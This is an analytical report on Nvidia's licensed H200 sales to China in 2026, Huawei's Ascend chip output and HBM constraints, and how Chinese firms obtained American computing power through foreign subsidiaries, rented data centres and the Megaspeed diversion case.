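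Nvidia (2026) wrote that it had made "a fraction of the allowed shipments" under its H200 licences. These shipments came to less than 1 per cent of the quarter's $89.0 billion in data-centre revenue, so Chinese customers had bought less than $890 million worth. If each chip cost $25,000, that is fewer than 36,000 chips.

The Financial Times' figure of about 20,000 chips for ByteDance and Tencent is consistent with this. At $25,000 to $30,000 each, they would have cost $500 million to $600 million, although some may have arrived after the quarter ended. The sales were also public knowledge before the press conference, since The Next Web had published *Nvidia ships first H200 chips to China* (2026) five days earlier, on 28 August.

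The same filing shows that Nvidia had been doubtful about selling the chips. In the first half of its financial year, which began in late January, it took a $0.4 billion charge for H200s and parts it did not expect to need, some already in stock and some it had promised to buy. It made the licensed shipments only after taking the charge.

A year earlier, Nvidia had taken a $4.5 billion charge for the H20, more than ten times as much. Nvidia could sell spare H200s almost anywhere but had few other buyers for the H20, so the difference doesn't mean that the H200's troubles in China mattered less.

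Nvidia's filing described its licences as covering "small amounts" of H200s, which is hard to accept because BIS had approved 579,868 Nvidia chips for China by 11 May. At $25,000 to $30,000 each, these would bring in $14 billion to $17 billion, or up to a fifth of what the data-centre business earned in that quarter. Nvidia had an obvious reason to play the number down, because investors were wondering about lost sales and members of Congress were already angry about the licences.

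### The $2.4 billion quarter

On 17 November Nvidia's interim chief executive, Colette Kress, told investors that the company had sold China $2.4 billion of licensed Hopper data-centre products in the quarter that ended on 25 October, Reuters reported. This was at least 2.7 times the previous quarter's figure, but only 2.2 per cent of the $107.6 billion that Nvidia reported for its whole data-centre business.

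On 26 August Nvidia forecast total revenue of about $108 billion, assuming no revenue from data-centre chips in China. Its actual revenue was $115.8 billion, and China accounted for nearly a third of the difference. Nvidia had already begun shipping the chips when it made that forecast, so leaving them out doesn't mean that the Chinese orders came as a surprise after August. It had made the same assumption in February, and was probably being careful not to promise revenue that either government could take away.

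Kress did not say how many chips the $2.4 billion paid for, and Nvidia does not publish what it charges. The number has to be estimated from an assumed price:

| Assumed price per chip | Chips sold | Share of the 579,868 Nvidia chips approved by 11 May |
|---|---|---|
| $25,000 | 96,000 | 17% |
| $30,000 | 80,000 | 14% |
| $60,000 | 40,000 | 7% |

A price of $25,000 to $30,000 per H200 seems most likely, though the evidence is indirect. Judging by the mainland prices AsiaOne reported, a server with eight H200s cost around 2 million yuan in autumn 2025, or 250,000 yuan (about $35,000) per chip. That figure includes a share of the rest of the server and whatever middlemen added while American sales were still banned, so Nvidia would presumably have charged a large customer less for the chip alone.

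The last row shows what happens if that is wrong. EconoTimes' *Hong Kong H200 Inventory Awaits Shipment* (2026) reports that a university procurement result of 21 October listed two H200 cards at 437,350 yuan (more than $60,000) each. That was the price for a buyer of two cards during a shortage, so it is a poor guide to what ByteDance paid for thousands.

The estimate is rough for other reasons too. Hopper also includes the H20, which needs a licence as well, and Kress did not give separate figures for the two chips. If Nvidia sold some H20s, it sold fewer H200s. It may also have sold complete boards carrying several chips and other parts, in which case the chips alone cost less than $2.4 billion.

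The percentages also depend on the licence records, which stop in May. BIS probably approved more chips over the summer. If it had approved another 200,000 Nvidia chips, for example, the share sold would fall to between 10 and 12 per cent.

The quarter's sales are hard to use to judge Lutnick's claim because he spoke partway through it. The quarter began on 27 July, so 38 of its 91 days had passed by the end of 2 September. If Nvidia had made the sales at a steady rate, it would have sold about $1 billion worth by then, or 33,000 to 40,000 chips. The real figure could be well below that, because Beijing had only recently started to let the chips in, or above it if Nvidia filled waiting orders at once.

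### The chips in Hong Kong

Nvidia has counted Hong Kong as part of China in its annual sales figures and may have done the same here, so the $2.4 billion may include chips that never reached the mainland. Those would still be real sales, since Beijing wanted companies to keep most of their H200s in Hong Kong, but the sales figure could differ a lot from mainland imports.

The report that about 600,000 H200s were stored in Hong Kong in early November is much harder to reconcile with Nvidia's licensed sales. At $25,000 each, the chips would be worth $15 billion, but Nvidia's licensed sales to China over the two quarters to 25 October were less than $3.3 billion. Chinese companies therefore cannot have bought most of those chips from Nvidia under the American licences.

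AsiaOne attributes the number to two people familiar with the matter and does not say who owned the chips. Nvidia might have sent them ahead and still been waiting for buyers, but it would have had to pay the 25 per cent duty on all of them when they passed through the United States. That could have cost more than $3 billion, and it's hard to see why Nvidia would take that risk. Some might have come through dealers in other countries, with Nvidia recording the sales there. Three people told the news agency that chips had reached China by indirect routes, but they spoke of small quantities.

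There may also never have been 600,000 chips in Hong Kong. The number is close to the 579,868 that BIS had approved for Nvidia, so someone may have mistaken the number companies were allowed to buy for the number in a warehouse, though this is a guess. Until someone explains how the chips got there, it seems wrong to count them as purchases, or as proof that Chinese companies had taken up the whole offer and only their government was blocking it.

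### Who held up the sales

The US government caused the first delay, because nobody could receive a chip under the new policy until BIS published its rule. Chinese customs blocked the H200 that same week, so the two governments were almost never open to a sale at the same time.

What happened next is less clear. In late January, Beijing reportedly approved the purchase of at least four times as many chips as Nvidia probably sold in its August-to-October quarter, but no H200s had arrived by mid-May.

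If the reports are right, China had not simply refused. The companies may have been unable to meet Beijing's conditions, which might have included a quota of Chinese chips, or Beijing may have changed its mind. Some of the trouble was probably also on the American side. Lutnick said in February that Nvidia "must live with" the licence conditions, presumably because the company wanted easier ones. In April, unnamed sources blamed disagreements over terms in both countries. Neither government has published its dealings with the buyers, so each side's share of the trouble in these months can't be reliably measured.

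The evidence from May onwards mainly suggests that Beijing was holding up the sales. By 11 May BIS had approved hundreds of thousands of chips, but none had shipped. Trump and his trade representative both said the decision was now China's. They had an interest in saying so, but Nvidia also told investors that it had the licences and that the Chinese government had restricted the sales. Nvidia needed the goodwill of both governments and had little to gain from blaming the wrong one.

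The order of events also supports this. The American rule stayed the same from January to October. In July Chinese officials told leading companies that they could get permission to buy limited numbers, and Nvidia's sales then rose from under $0.9 billion in one quarter to $2.4 billion in the next. If the American conditions had been the main obstacle, a change of policy in Beijing should not have made so much difference. American changes may also have contributed, since BIS sets detailed conditions for each licence and may have relaxed some, and Kessler was reportedly pressing his staff to approve applications faster. But Nvidia had far more licences than it could use, so faster approvals would not have helped much unless the new licences were for different buyers.

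The 25 per cent duty, an American condition that might have put Chinese buyers off, apparently didn't raise their prices. Nvidia told investors that it had been unable to pass any of the duty on to its customers and did not expect to. If Nvidia declared the whole $2.4 billion at the sale price, the US government would have collected about $600 million in duty.

So the duty made the sales less attractive to Nvidia, not to Chinese buyers. Nvidia could probably still profit from them, because across all its products it keeps about 75 cents of each dollar of revenue after production costs, which leaves room for a 25 per cent duty. But it pays no such duty on chips sold in Texas, and this matters more when it is short of supplies.

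### Why Nvidia stopped

Kress said Nvidia had no current plans for further shipments, but did not explain why it had stopped or say whether it would start again, Reuters reported. Nvidia's forecast of $130 billion for the next quarter assumed no revenue from data-centre chips in China, according to secwatch.observer's *Nvidia Q3 FY27 revenue $115.8B, up 103% YoY* (2026). Nvidia usually made that assumption, but this time it had also stopped shipping.

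Beijing may have been the reason. In early November it had still not approved large-scale imports, and Nvidia could have run out of orders that Chinese officials would allow. But Beijing had reportedly been ready to approve up to nearly 200,000 chips, and on the estimate above, companies had bought perhaps half that many, even counting the earlier shipments.

The timing suggests that Nvidia stopped because of American politics instead. Kress spoke the day after BIS restricted exports to foreign data centres that serve Chinese companies, and within a week or so of Huang's resignation. The new rule did not ban H200 sales to China itself, so it did not force Nvidia to stop. But the board was clearly worried. On the same day, Nvidia announced a board committee to oversee national security policy and export controls, according to Technopolis News. The company's new chair, Harvey Jones, said that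 "national security dynamics are making major changes in our marketplace", quoted in Deccan Chronicle's *Nvidia Stops Selling AI Chips to China Despite US Approval* (2026).

Another possible explanation is that Nvidia had sold the H200s it had to spare. Stock that cost $0.4 billion to make would sell for about $1.6 billion at the company's average margin. This estimate is rough because the charge Nvidia took earlier in the year also covered supplies it had not yet received, but the leftover chips could have made up a good part of its sales to China. Nvidia was short of supplies for its newer products and had little reason to make more H200s that would carry a 25 per cent duty. Under the January rule, it would also have had to certify that making them took no capacity away from American customers.

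Political caution and a shrinking stock could both have contributed, and the public evidence doesn't show how much each mattered. A lack of sales after 17 November is not evidence that China was refusing the chips, because Nvidia was no longer supplying them.

### Three versions of the claim

The strictest version of the claim, that China bought no H200s, was true in April, when Lutnick told the Senate something close to it. It was false by 2 September. Nvidia had reported sales to its investors a week earlier, and the Financial Times had named two of the buyers. If Lutnick did say "They did not buy the chips", as two Korean newspapers reported, he was probably repeating what had been true in the spring.

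Lutnick's claim is better supported if he meant that China had bought few of the chips, which is the natural reading of "haven't really taken it up". The 20,000 chips that ByteDance and Tencent had reportedly received were about 3 per cent of the Nvidia chips that BIS had approved by May. At $25,000 a chip, Nvidia could have sold at most about 6 per cent of the approved number by 26 July. Sales in August may have added to this, but China had probably still bought few by the day he spoke.

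By late October, "few" was much more debatable. China had still bought only about a sixth of the chips BIS had approved, but BIS had approved a very large number. In May, analysts had expected a working export system to bring Nvidia $3.5 billion to $4 billion a year from China, and Nvidia took in $2.4 billion in three months. That was more than half of its average quarterly sales to China in the financial year that ended in January 2025, which included gaming chips and everything else it sold there. Lutnick could not have known this in early September, but he judged the offer a failure based on a few months of sales, just as they were starting to grow.

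The claim that China had no interest in the chips is the weakest of the three. Companies placed orders in early 2026 and withdrew them when their government obstructed the purchases. In October buyers faced prices three times those of a year earlier, and some were getting chips through intermediaries. The best evidence for Lutnick is Nvidia's statement that demand for the H200 had "diminished". But in the same paragraph Nvidia said that Beijing was restricting sales, and a company that cannot import a chip has little reason to keep an order open.

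It is harder to say what the Chinese government wanted, because it seems to have changed its policy several times in 2026. "Refused" fairly describes its position in the spring. By the time Lutnick spoke, Beijing was rationing the chips so tightly that about two thirds of the H200s BIS had licensed would have gone unsold even if companies had bought their full ration.

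## Whether Chinese chips can replace American ones

Beijing could ration H200s because Chinese companies had other chips to buy, above all Huawei's Ascend series. Eric Xu, one of Huawei's rotating chairmen, said that Ascend had overtaken Nvidia in China by October 2026. Luo Xia (2026), reporting his remarks on the Chinese business site Huxiu, pointed out that Xu gave no figures. Xu also said that Huawei was still far from meeting Chinese demand, and told its suppliers to increase production quickly.

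Both remarks are probably true. Ascend chips can now do much of the work that a Chinese company would use an H200 for, but it takes more of them, and Huawei cannot make nearly enough.

### Ascend chips against the H200

| Chip | TPP | Memory (GB) | Memory bandwidth (GB/s) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nvidia H200 | about 15,800 | 141 | 4,800 |
| Huawei Ascend 910C | about 12,000 | 128 | 3,200 |
| Huawei Ascend 950PR | about 8,000 | 128 | 1,600 |
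| Huawei Ascend 950DT | about 8,000 | 144 | 4,000 |

The figures for the two 950 chips follow the roadmap Xu (2025) presented in *Groundbreaking SuperPoD Interconnect* three months before Trump's offer. Huawei was mass-producing the 950PR early in 2026 and scheduled the 950DT for the last quarter.

Huawei's newer 950 chips calculate more slowly than its 910C, but the 910C is a poor guide to what China can make. The House Select Committee on China told Lutnick that the analysis firm TechInsights had found key parts from foreign companies (TSMC, Samsung and SK Hynix) inside it. Huawei has to rely much more on Chinese factories for the 950.

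Epoch AI, a research institute that tracks computing power, thinks Huawei gave the 950 smaller dies than the 910C so that more of them would work. A die is the piece of silicon that does the calculating, and one defect can ruin it, so large dies fail more often. The 910C has two dies of about 665 square millimetres each, and the 950 has two of about 400. In an example Epoch AI uses, 70 per cent of small phone chips work. At the same defect rate, about 18 per cent of the 910C's dies would work and 35 per cent of the 950's. Each wafer, the disc of silicon from which a factory cuts the dies, also holds more of the smaller ones, so it would yield about three times as many working dies for the 950 as for the 910C.

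The two 950 chips share a design but use different memory, because answering a question involves two kinds of work. The chip first processes the whole question at once, which takes a lot of calculation for each byte it reads from memory. It then writes the answer one token at a time, rereading the model's parameters for each one. The 950PR suits the first stage, where its slow memory matters less. Huawei intends the 950DT for the second stage and for training.

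Despite its lower TPP, the 950 is about as fast as the H200 on 4-bit numbers. It can do about 2,000 trillion operations a second on them, while the H200 has no special hardware for them and has to process them at its 8-bit speed. Developers often store finished models in 4 bits, but they still do most training with longer numbers.

Price doesn't seem to be the main obstacle. Luo Xia reports that the price of the 950PR rose from about 60,000 yuan at the start of 2026 to more than 80,000, or roughly $11,000. That is somewhat less than half the likely price of an H200, and the 950PR has about half the H200's TPP.

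### Linking weaker chips together

A large model runs on many chips, which pass results to one another at every step. Nvidia's NVL72 joins 72 Blackwell chips in one rack with copper cables, which are fast but work only over short distances. Huawei's CloudMatrix 384 joins 384 Ascend 910Cs across 16 racks, with optical fibre between the racks. Each 910C can send data at less than half the speed of a chip in the NVL72.

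By Huawei's figures, the whole system does up to 300 quadrillion 16-bit operations a second. An NVL72 does about 180 quadrillion. Huawei's system is therefore about two thirds faster, but it uses more than five times as many chips.

Huawei's CloudMatrix system also uses far more electricity. *The DeepSeek Leak and China's AI Hardware Claims* (Cunningham 2026) estimates that 42 of them would draw about 23 megawatts, or nearly 550 kilowatts each. An NVL72 draws roughly 130 kilowatts. The Huawei system needs about two and a half times as much electricity per calculation.

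China can supply the extra electricity its chips need more easily than it can supply the chips themselves. The House committee's letter quoted the research firm SemiAnalysis as saying that "China has no power constraints, just silicon constraints". The newer Chinese chips are also more energy-efficient. Cunningham estimates that a 950DT uses about as much energy per token as Nvidia's GB300, a newer Blackwell product, while a 910C uses about three times as much.

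Huawei's next system, the Atlas 950 SuperPoD, links up to 8,192 chips. Xu said it would have 56.8 times as many processors as the system Nvidia was planning for 2026, and 6.7 times the computing power. By his figures, each Nvidia processor has more than eight times the computing power of a Huawei one. Nvidia was counting each of the two dies in a chip as a processor at the time, so a complete Nvidia chip has about 17 times the computing power of a Huawei chip.

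The distance between chips is also a problem at this size. In a CloudMatrix, any chip can exchange data with any other at full speed. Epoch AI says Huawei cannot do this with 8,192 chips, so Huawei groups them into racks of 64 and pods of 1,024, and traffic between distant chips has to share connections. Huawei has not published measurements showing how much this slows the system.

It affects some models less than others. Many recent models consist of hundreds of "experts", smaller networks of which only a few process each token. A developer can spread the experts over many weak chips. The chips then have to exchange many very short messages, which Huawei's design handles fairly well.

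Cunningham estimates that a GB300, which has about twice the memory and bandwidth of an Ascend 950DT, generates about three times as many tokens. In training, it does the work of eight to ten 950DTs, because training needs more calculation and constant communication across the whole cluster. A GB300 is about two and a half times as fast as an H200 on 8-bit numbers, so an H200 might be worth three or four 950DTs for training. This rough conversion suggests that a Chinese developer would gain more from an H200 than its TPP implies.

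### How many chips Huawei can make

Epoch AI's median estimate is that Huawei will make 1.5 million Ascends in 2026, up from 800,000 in 2025. It breaks the 2026 figure down by the source of the memory:

| Chip | Number | Memory |
|---|---|---|
| 950PR | 750,000 | Cheaper, slower memory, probably Chinese |
| 910C | 430,000 | Foreign memory from an old stockpile, or smuggled in 2025 |
| 950DT | 240,000 | Chinese high-bandwidth memory |
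| 950DT | 80,000 | Smuggled high-bandwidth memory |

Together these chips have the computing power of about 880,000 H200s, less than 4 per cent of what Epoch AI expects Nvidia to produce worldwide. Without the foreign memory, the figure would be closer to 500,000. Epoch AI estimates that Huawei accounts for about 80 per cent of Chinese AI computing output, which would make the national total equivalent to about 1.1 million H200s.

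These figures make the American offer look smaller than CNAS's figures did. The chips BIS had approved by May, equal to about 976,000 H200s, would match about 13 months of Huawei's output instead of two and a half years of China's. That is still a lot of chips, and exporters had applied to sell China 3.4 million, nearly four times what Huawei could supply.

Much of the difference between the forecasts comes from the 950PR. CNAS relied on earlier forecasts in which 910Cs made up most of the total. Without the 950PRs, Epoch AI's estimate falls to the equivalent of about 500,000 H200s, close to the higher of the two forecasts that CNAS averaged.

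Forecasters also differ in whether they count finished chips or the dies inside them. RCR Wireless' *Huawei to double output of Ascend AI chips* (2025) summarised a Bloomberg report that Huawei planned to make 600,000 910Cs in 2026, and up to 1.6 million dies across all its Ascend models. Each 910C contains two dies, so the 600,000 chips would use 1.2 million dies. Mistaking the 1.6 million dies for finished chips would make Huawei's planned output look about twice as large as it was.

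The highest estimate came from White House officials weighing the H200 decision, who thought Huawei might make "a few million" 910Cs in 2026, according to the Bloomberg report that the House committee quoted. Three million would equal about 2.3 million H200s. The estimate now looks far too high, and it may have made the offer seem less risky than it was.

### The two bottlenecks

SMIC, China's leading contract chipmaker, cannot buy the extreme ultraviolet machines that print the densest chips. It uses an older kind of light and prints the finest patterns in several passes, which takes longer and makes errors more likely. Epoch AI puts SMIC's best process at 113 million transistors per square millimetre. TSMC fits 224 million into the same area for Nvidia's Rubin chips.

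SMIC could still make many more AI dies than Huawei needs. SemiAnalysis estimated that SMIC would have capacity for 60,000 advanced wafers a month in 2026 and 80,000 in 2027. If all of that capacity went to Huawei's Ascend AI chips, Huawei could have tens of millions of dies a year. But Huawei's phones need advanced chips too, and Luo Xia reports that Richard Yu, who runs the phone business, admitted there was not enough capacity for both.

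For now, high-bandwidth memory (HBM) seems to be the tighter limit. HBM is a stack of memory dies that sits right beside the processor, connected to it by thousands of tiny wires. The United States restricted sales of HBM to China in December 2024. Chinese companies had stockpiled about 13 million stacks by then, but Epoch AI expects Huawei to use up its share in 2026.

CXMT, China's largest memory maker, is supposed to fill the gap. Epoch AI's forecast assumes that CXMT will use 30,000 wafers a month for HBM by the end of 2026 and 100,000 by the end of 2028. This may be too optimistic. In late November, Downing (2026) reported in *China's memory giants have a record year as Huawei ships HBM* that no Chinese maker was producing HBM in volume yet, and that Huawei had not said where its HBM came from. If Chinese HBM is late, Epoch AI's 240,000 950DTs are the part of its estimate most at risk.

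Other signs point to a shortage. The 910C had sold out by late August, according to Liang's *Huawei's Ascend 910C sold out in China* (2026). Stan's *HBM smuggling* (2026) relays a report that Huawei had asked some customers to find their own HBM, and that a Shenzhen broker put the price of one unit at about $4,000, up from several hundred dollars a year earlier. Huawei is about to present its own HBM design, with twice as many data connections in the same space as the chips Samsung and SK Hynix mass-produce, according to TechNode's *Huawei plans to unveil HBM design to challenge Samsung and SK hynix* (2026), though someone still has to manufacture the design.

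More memory would not close the gap with Nvidia. *How far behind Nvidia is Huawei?* (Somala and Bye, 2026) projects that Huawei will stay about four years behind until 2030, because Nvidia's chips are improving faster. That gap matters less to a company deciding whether to wait for H200s, because the H200 is itself an old chip.

### Moving a model to Huawei's software

Running a finished model on Ascend chips is easier than training one on them. PyTorch works with CANN, Huawei's equivalent of CUDA, but engineers still have to check that the model's answers match those it gives on an Nvidia chip.

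Sometimes the number format has to change. DeepSeek trains its models with 8-bit floating-point numbers, which cover a wide range of values by storing an exponent. The 910C can't process these, so DeepSeek has converted its models to 8-bit integers to run on that chip. Integers are evenly spaced, so the conversion loses some precision, and engineers have to make sure the model has not got worse.

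Huawei removed some of these difficulties in the 950, which handles 8-bit floating-point numbers directly. It also supports CUDA's style of programming, where a programmer writes instructions for one piece of data and the chip applies them to thousands. Earlier Ascends required programmers to arrange the data in blocks. Huawei thought supporting the CUDA style was important enough to give it space on the die even while making the die smaller.

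Training is harder because thousands of chips have to stay synchronized for weeks, and a fault in any one of them can hold up the rest. Huawei sent engineers to help DeepSeek train its R2 model on Ascend chips, but they never completed a training run, and DeepSeek went back to Nvidia. Epoch AI's *Why China isn't about to leap ahead of the West on compute* describes the software for Chinese chips as bug-prone and poorly documented, and predicts that developers will keep training on Western chips when they can get them.

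To get outsiders to help, Huawei has promised to open CANN's code and to give developers 1,500 quadrillion operations a second of computing power each year. That equals five CloudMatrix systems, which is useful for testing software but not for training large models. DeepSeek's contribution may matter more. Luo Xia reports that DeepSeek has published tools that let programmers use the same Python commands for Nvidia and Ascend chips, so they have less code to rewrite.

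### Models that already use Chinese chips

The best evidence that China can train a large model on its own chips comes from Meituan, a food-delivery company. It trained LongCat 2.0 on more than 50,000 Chinese accelerators and announced the model in June 2026. LongCat has 1.6 trillion parameters but uses only about 48 billion of them for each token. At six operations per active parameter per token, training on 35 trillion tokens took about 10²⁵ operations.

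Meituan did not name the chip but said that each one had less memory than Nvidia's 80-gigabyte H800, which rules out the 910C and the 950. Cunningham therefore suspects it was an older Huawei chip, the 910B, or something similar, and estimates that the final run took about 33 days. ByteDance had reportedly received 10,000 H200s by August. By the rough calculation used earlier, that many H200s could have done the same work in about a month if nothing broke down.

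LongCat is capable but performs below the best models. Huawei has also trained its own model, Pangu Ultra, on about 6,000 Ascend chips, running them at about 30 per cent of their theoretical speed.

DeepSeek's V4 is a less clear case. Huawei said its Ascend chips had done some of the training but did not say which part. DeepSeek's founder, Liang Wenfeng, reportedly said in a leaked talk with investors that the company had about 16,000 Huawei accelerators. Cunningham estimates that these could process 11 to 17 trillion tokens a day if most of the work went to the smaller version of V4. DeepSeek's customers probably need 3 to 10 trillion a day. Huawei's chips could therefore plausibly serve all of them, but this does not show that DeepSeek used the chips for the long first stage of training.

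Chinese developers could probably do more of their training on Chinese chips. Cunningham calculates that 50,000 Huawei 950DTs could train a model the size of Moonshot's Kimi K3 in about 49 days, or 33 to 146 days depending on how often the cluster failed. The same number of Nvidia GB300s might take five days. That final training run often uses a fifth or less of the computing that goes into a new model, because developers test many ideas first. DeepSeek and Moonshot still appear to keep Nvidia chips for their most important training runs. *Huawei unveils new chip technologies* (AP, 2026) cites analysts who say Chinese developers often still rely on American chips for training.

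This fits Beijing's decision to reserve H200s for training. Companies that can get enough Chinese chips can already use them instead of H200s to run models. Replacing H200s for training is slower and takes more engineers, but Meituan has shown that it is possible.

### Whether American sales would slow Chinese chipmaking

If American chips hold Huawei back, as Lutnick and Nvidia expected, Chinese chipmaking should have slowed when Washington allowed sales and sped up when it blocked them. In practice both governments kept changing their rules:

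| | 2024 | August to November 2025 | 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Washington | Allows the H20 | Allows the H20 again | Allows the H200 with a licence |
| Beijing | Mostly lets companies buy | Discourages the H20, then bans foreign chips from state-funded data centres | Blocks the H200, then rations it |
| Nvidia's sales in China | $12 billion to $15 billion of H20s | Almost no H20s | Less than $3.3 billion of licensed chips in the two quarters to 25 October |
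| Huawei | Stockpiles foreign dies and memory | Plans to double output of the 910C | Makes an estimated 1.5 million Ascends |

American sales of H20 chips to China were large in 2024, by Brookings' figure, but Huawei was still expanding. Epoch AI says Huawei obtained about $500 million of TSMC's wafers that year through another company and added to its stock of memory. The H20 sales therefore did not stop Huawei from investing, though it might have invested even more without them.

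The two American decisions to allow sales provide little evidence about whether Chinese chips can replace American ones, because few sales followed. According to Huang, Nvidia's share of the Chinese market had fallen to zero by October 2025, three months after Washington allowed H20 sales to resume. Beijing's pressure on buyers explains this much better than the change in American policy does.

Market shares in 2026 are just as hard to interpret. In June, Brookings put the American share at "exactly zero". *Huawei and Cambricon tighten grip on China's AI chip market* (Deng, 2026) said the same month that the two companies were set to dominate. *China's homegrown AI accelerators to supply 90% of the country's domestic market*, in Tom's Hardware, attributed that forecast to analysts. Nvidia then sold $2.4 billion of licensed chips in one quarter, and Huawei still could not meet demand.

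When a company sells everything it makes, its market share is a poor measure of whether imports are hurting it. Suppose Huawei sells chips equivalent to 900,000 H200s and Nvidia sells 100,000, giving Huawei 90 per cent of the market. If Nvidia then sells 900,000, Huawei's share drops to half, but Huawei still sells as many chips as before and has as much money for its next design.

Investment did not fall after the H200 offer either. Beijing set aside nearly $70 billion for chipmaking the month Trump announced the offer. CXMT's shares rose nearly 500 per cent on their first day of trading in the summer of 2026, and ByteDance, which was also buying H200s, signed a $7 billion supply agreement with CXMT. In September Huawei brought the training version of its next chip forward by three quarters, according to *Huawei pulls Ascend roadmap forward again* (Peddie, 2026). But investors knew that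 Beijing was protecting Chinese chipmakers, and the worldwide memory shortage would have helped CXMT anyway. New factories and chips also take years to plan, so a few months of H200 sales could hardly have changed those plans.

If American chip sales slow Huawei, the effect will probably appear first in software, because engineers with H200s have less reason to struggle with Huawei's CANN software. Nvidia told investors in August that its absence from China's data centres was helping competitors win over customers and developers. Nvidia has a reason to stress this because it wants to sell there, but DeepSeek's tools for Huawei's Ascend chips are an example of the shift it described.

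Beijing's rationing might eventually have provided a better test. Some developers were getting H200s for training and others were not, so researchers could have compared how much each group improved its software for Chinese chips. The comparison could still have been skewed, because officials were choosing who got the H200s and would probably have favoured the strongest developers. Nvidia stopped shipping in November, too soon for a difference to show.

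## Whether Chinese firms get American computing power by other routes

While Beijing rationed H200s at home, Chinese companies were using faster American chips in other countries. They bought some through foreign subsidiaries and rented others from data centres, many in Southeast Asia. US officials also suspect that some companies sent chips to China without a licence. Nobody has published a reliable total, but the reported figures suggest that Chinese companies got more American computing power in these ways than from the H200s Nvidia sold them under licence.

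A company that can train its models on Blackwell chips in Malaysia has less reason to ask the NDRC for permission to import the older H200. Low H200 sales are therefore weak evidence about how much Chinese companies want American computing power.

### Buying and renting abroad

American rules have long treated buying chips abroad very differently from renting them. Since November 2023, exporters have needed a licence to send advanced AI chips to a company headquartered in China, even if the chips are going to its office in Malaysia.

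The rules became confusing in May 2025, when the Trump administration announced that it would not enforce the AI Diffusion Rule, a worldwide licensing system the Biden administration had issued that January. Some sellers apparently took this to mean they could supply chips to the foreign subsidiaries of Chinese companies without a licence. *The U.S. is closing a loophole* (Tolomia, 2026) cites a Reuters report in which a source in the chip supply chain said hundreds of thousands of chips were sold this way over about a year.

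Renting computing power was legal. BIS advised in 2009 that providing it over a network was not an export and reaffirmed this in 2014, according to the law firm Wiley's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Remote Access to Supercomputing Capabilities* (2026). BIS reasoned that the chip stays where it is. The customer sends in data and programs and gets back results.

But a trained AI model can be worth more than the chips used to train it. A company that trains a model in a rented data centre can download the model's parameters afterwards. At 16 bits each, 100 billion parameters take up about 200 gigabytes, which fits on a memory card.

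Foreign data centres suit training better than inference. A training run can take place almost anywhere, but inference serves users who want quick answers, and Chinese law restricts sending personal data abroad. Renting abroad therefore competes most directly with buying H200s for training, the use for which Beijing was willing to approve them.

Aivres, a Californian server maker, was a large supplier to these data centres. Its Chinese parent, Inspur, has been on the Entity List since 2023, but Aivres has not. *Nvidia chip export loophole clouds US-China AI summit talks* (Pao, 2026) summarises a New York Times investigation which found that Aivres exported at least $5.6 billion of technology to Southeast Asia between April 2024 and February 2026. More than $3 billion of that was computers with Blackwell chips, and the servers' eventual users included ByteDance and Alibaba. Nvidia replied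 that it does not support diversion and sells only to well-known partners, which work with it to follow the export rules.

The Bureau of Industry and Security wrote a rule in September 2025 to extend the Entity List's restrictions to affiliates of listed companies, then suspended it that November, after the trade truce in Busan. Its *Extension of the Suspension of Expansion of End-User Controls for Affiliates* (2026) prolongs the suspension until 10 January 2027, the day the truce is due to expire. It is unclear how much the rule would have affected Aivres, since a sale from Nvidia to a company in California is not an export.

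American cloud companies also rent chips to Chinese customers. Oracle had a $7 billion deal to lease chips to Tencent, according to a New York Times report cited in *Scott Bessent says Treasury wanted to blacklist Megaspeed 'for months'* (Rogelberg, 2026). Cancelling the deal would have stopped a shipment of 100,000 advanced Nvidia chips.

### The Megaspeed case

Megaspeed, a Singapore company that rents out computing power, is the best-known case of suspected diversion. It was one of Nvidia's largest customers. *Commerce moves to place new restrictions on sale of AI chips abroad* (Johnson, 2026) cites reports of $12 billion in deals between the two companies and says some of the chips may have gone to China. Rogelberg recounts a stronger allegation from The Information, which reported that Megaspeed and a Malaysian subsidiary had shipped at least $7.5 billion worth of Nvidia chips to China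 over two years.

*US Adds Megaspeed to Trade Blacklist in Nvidia Chip-Smuggling Scandal* (Faisal, 2026) reports that Megaspeed denies wrongdoing and says its business is lawful. No court has ruled on the allegations. Megaspeed could have been acting legally if it only rented Chinese customers the use of chips that stayed in Malaysia. Sending the chips to China without a licence would be illegal, so investigators need to know where they went.

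American officials opened their investigation in 2024. In May 2025 they asked Nvidia for records of its direct and indirect sales to Megaspeed, and Nvidia put the company on its internal "no-sell" list the next month. US and Singaporean officials also inspected a site and interviewed Megaspeed's then chief executive. The Commerce and Justice departments disclosed these steps in a joint statement on 17 November 2026, according to ChinaTechNews' *U.S. Adds Alibaba-Linked Firm and Megaspeed Entities to Export Blacklist* (2026). The Justice Department now leads a criminal investigation.

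Singapore has investigated possible false declarations about servers that went through Singapore to Malaysia and may then have gone elsewhere, according to the Associated Press' *Trump administration moves to block China from indirect access* (2026). Malaysia is checking whether companies re-exported chips. Its trade ministry said the country "will not allow itself to be used to get around export controls".

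BIS added Megaspeed and six other companies to the Entity List on 23 November. *Megaspeed on US blacklist* (Liang, 2026) reports that exporters now need a licence to deal with them and that BIS will probably refuse it. ChinaTechNews identifies one of the seven, Apex Enterprise Solutions, as a Singaporean subsidiary of Alibaba. Alibaba itself still had BIS's approval to buy 75,000 chips for use in China.

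Bot Mutiny's *Commerce Adds Megaspeed and Six Other Companies to Entity List* (2026) points out that BIS's stated reason for the listing was a "significant risk" that the companies were or would become involved in diversion. BIS can list a company on that basis without proving that it broke the law, so the listing does not settle whether Megaspeed diverted any chips. The listing came 17 months after Nvidia decided to stop selling to Megaspeed, so it probably matters more for the company's other suppliers.

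Jensen Huang resigned as Nvidia's chief executive on 12 November after scrutiny of his ties to Megaspeed's former chief executive, whom US intelligence suspects of working for China. Nvidia announced its halt to H200 shipments five days later.

### How much computing power this adds up to

The reported amounts vary a lot in reliability:

| Route | Reported amount | Basis |
|---|---|---|
| Sales to foreign subsidiaries of Chinese companies, May 2025 to May 2026 | "Hundreds of thousands" of chips | One source in the chip supply chain |
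| Aivres' exports to Southeast Asia, April 2024 to February 2026 | $5.6 billion, including over $3 billion of Blackwell computers | A newspaper's review of shipping records, corporate documents and contracts |
| Oracle's lease to Tencent | $7 billion, involving 100,000 chips | A newspaper report |
| Suspected diversion to China through Megaspeed, over two years | At least $7.5 billion | An allegation in the press; Megaspeed denies wrongdoing |
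| Nvidia's licensed sales to China, two quarters to 25 October 2026 | Less than $3.3 billion | Nvidia's own accounts |

These amounts shouldn't be added together. Some may overlap; for example, a server that Aivres exported could also be counted in the sales to Chinese subsidiaries. The lease amount is for using chips over some period, while the others are for hardware.

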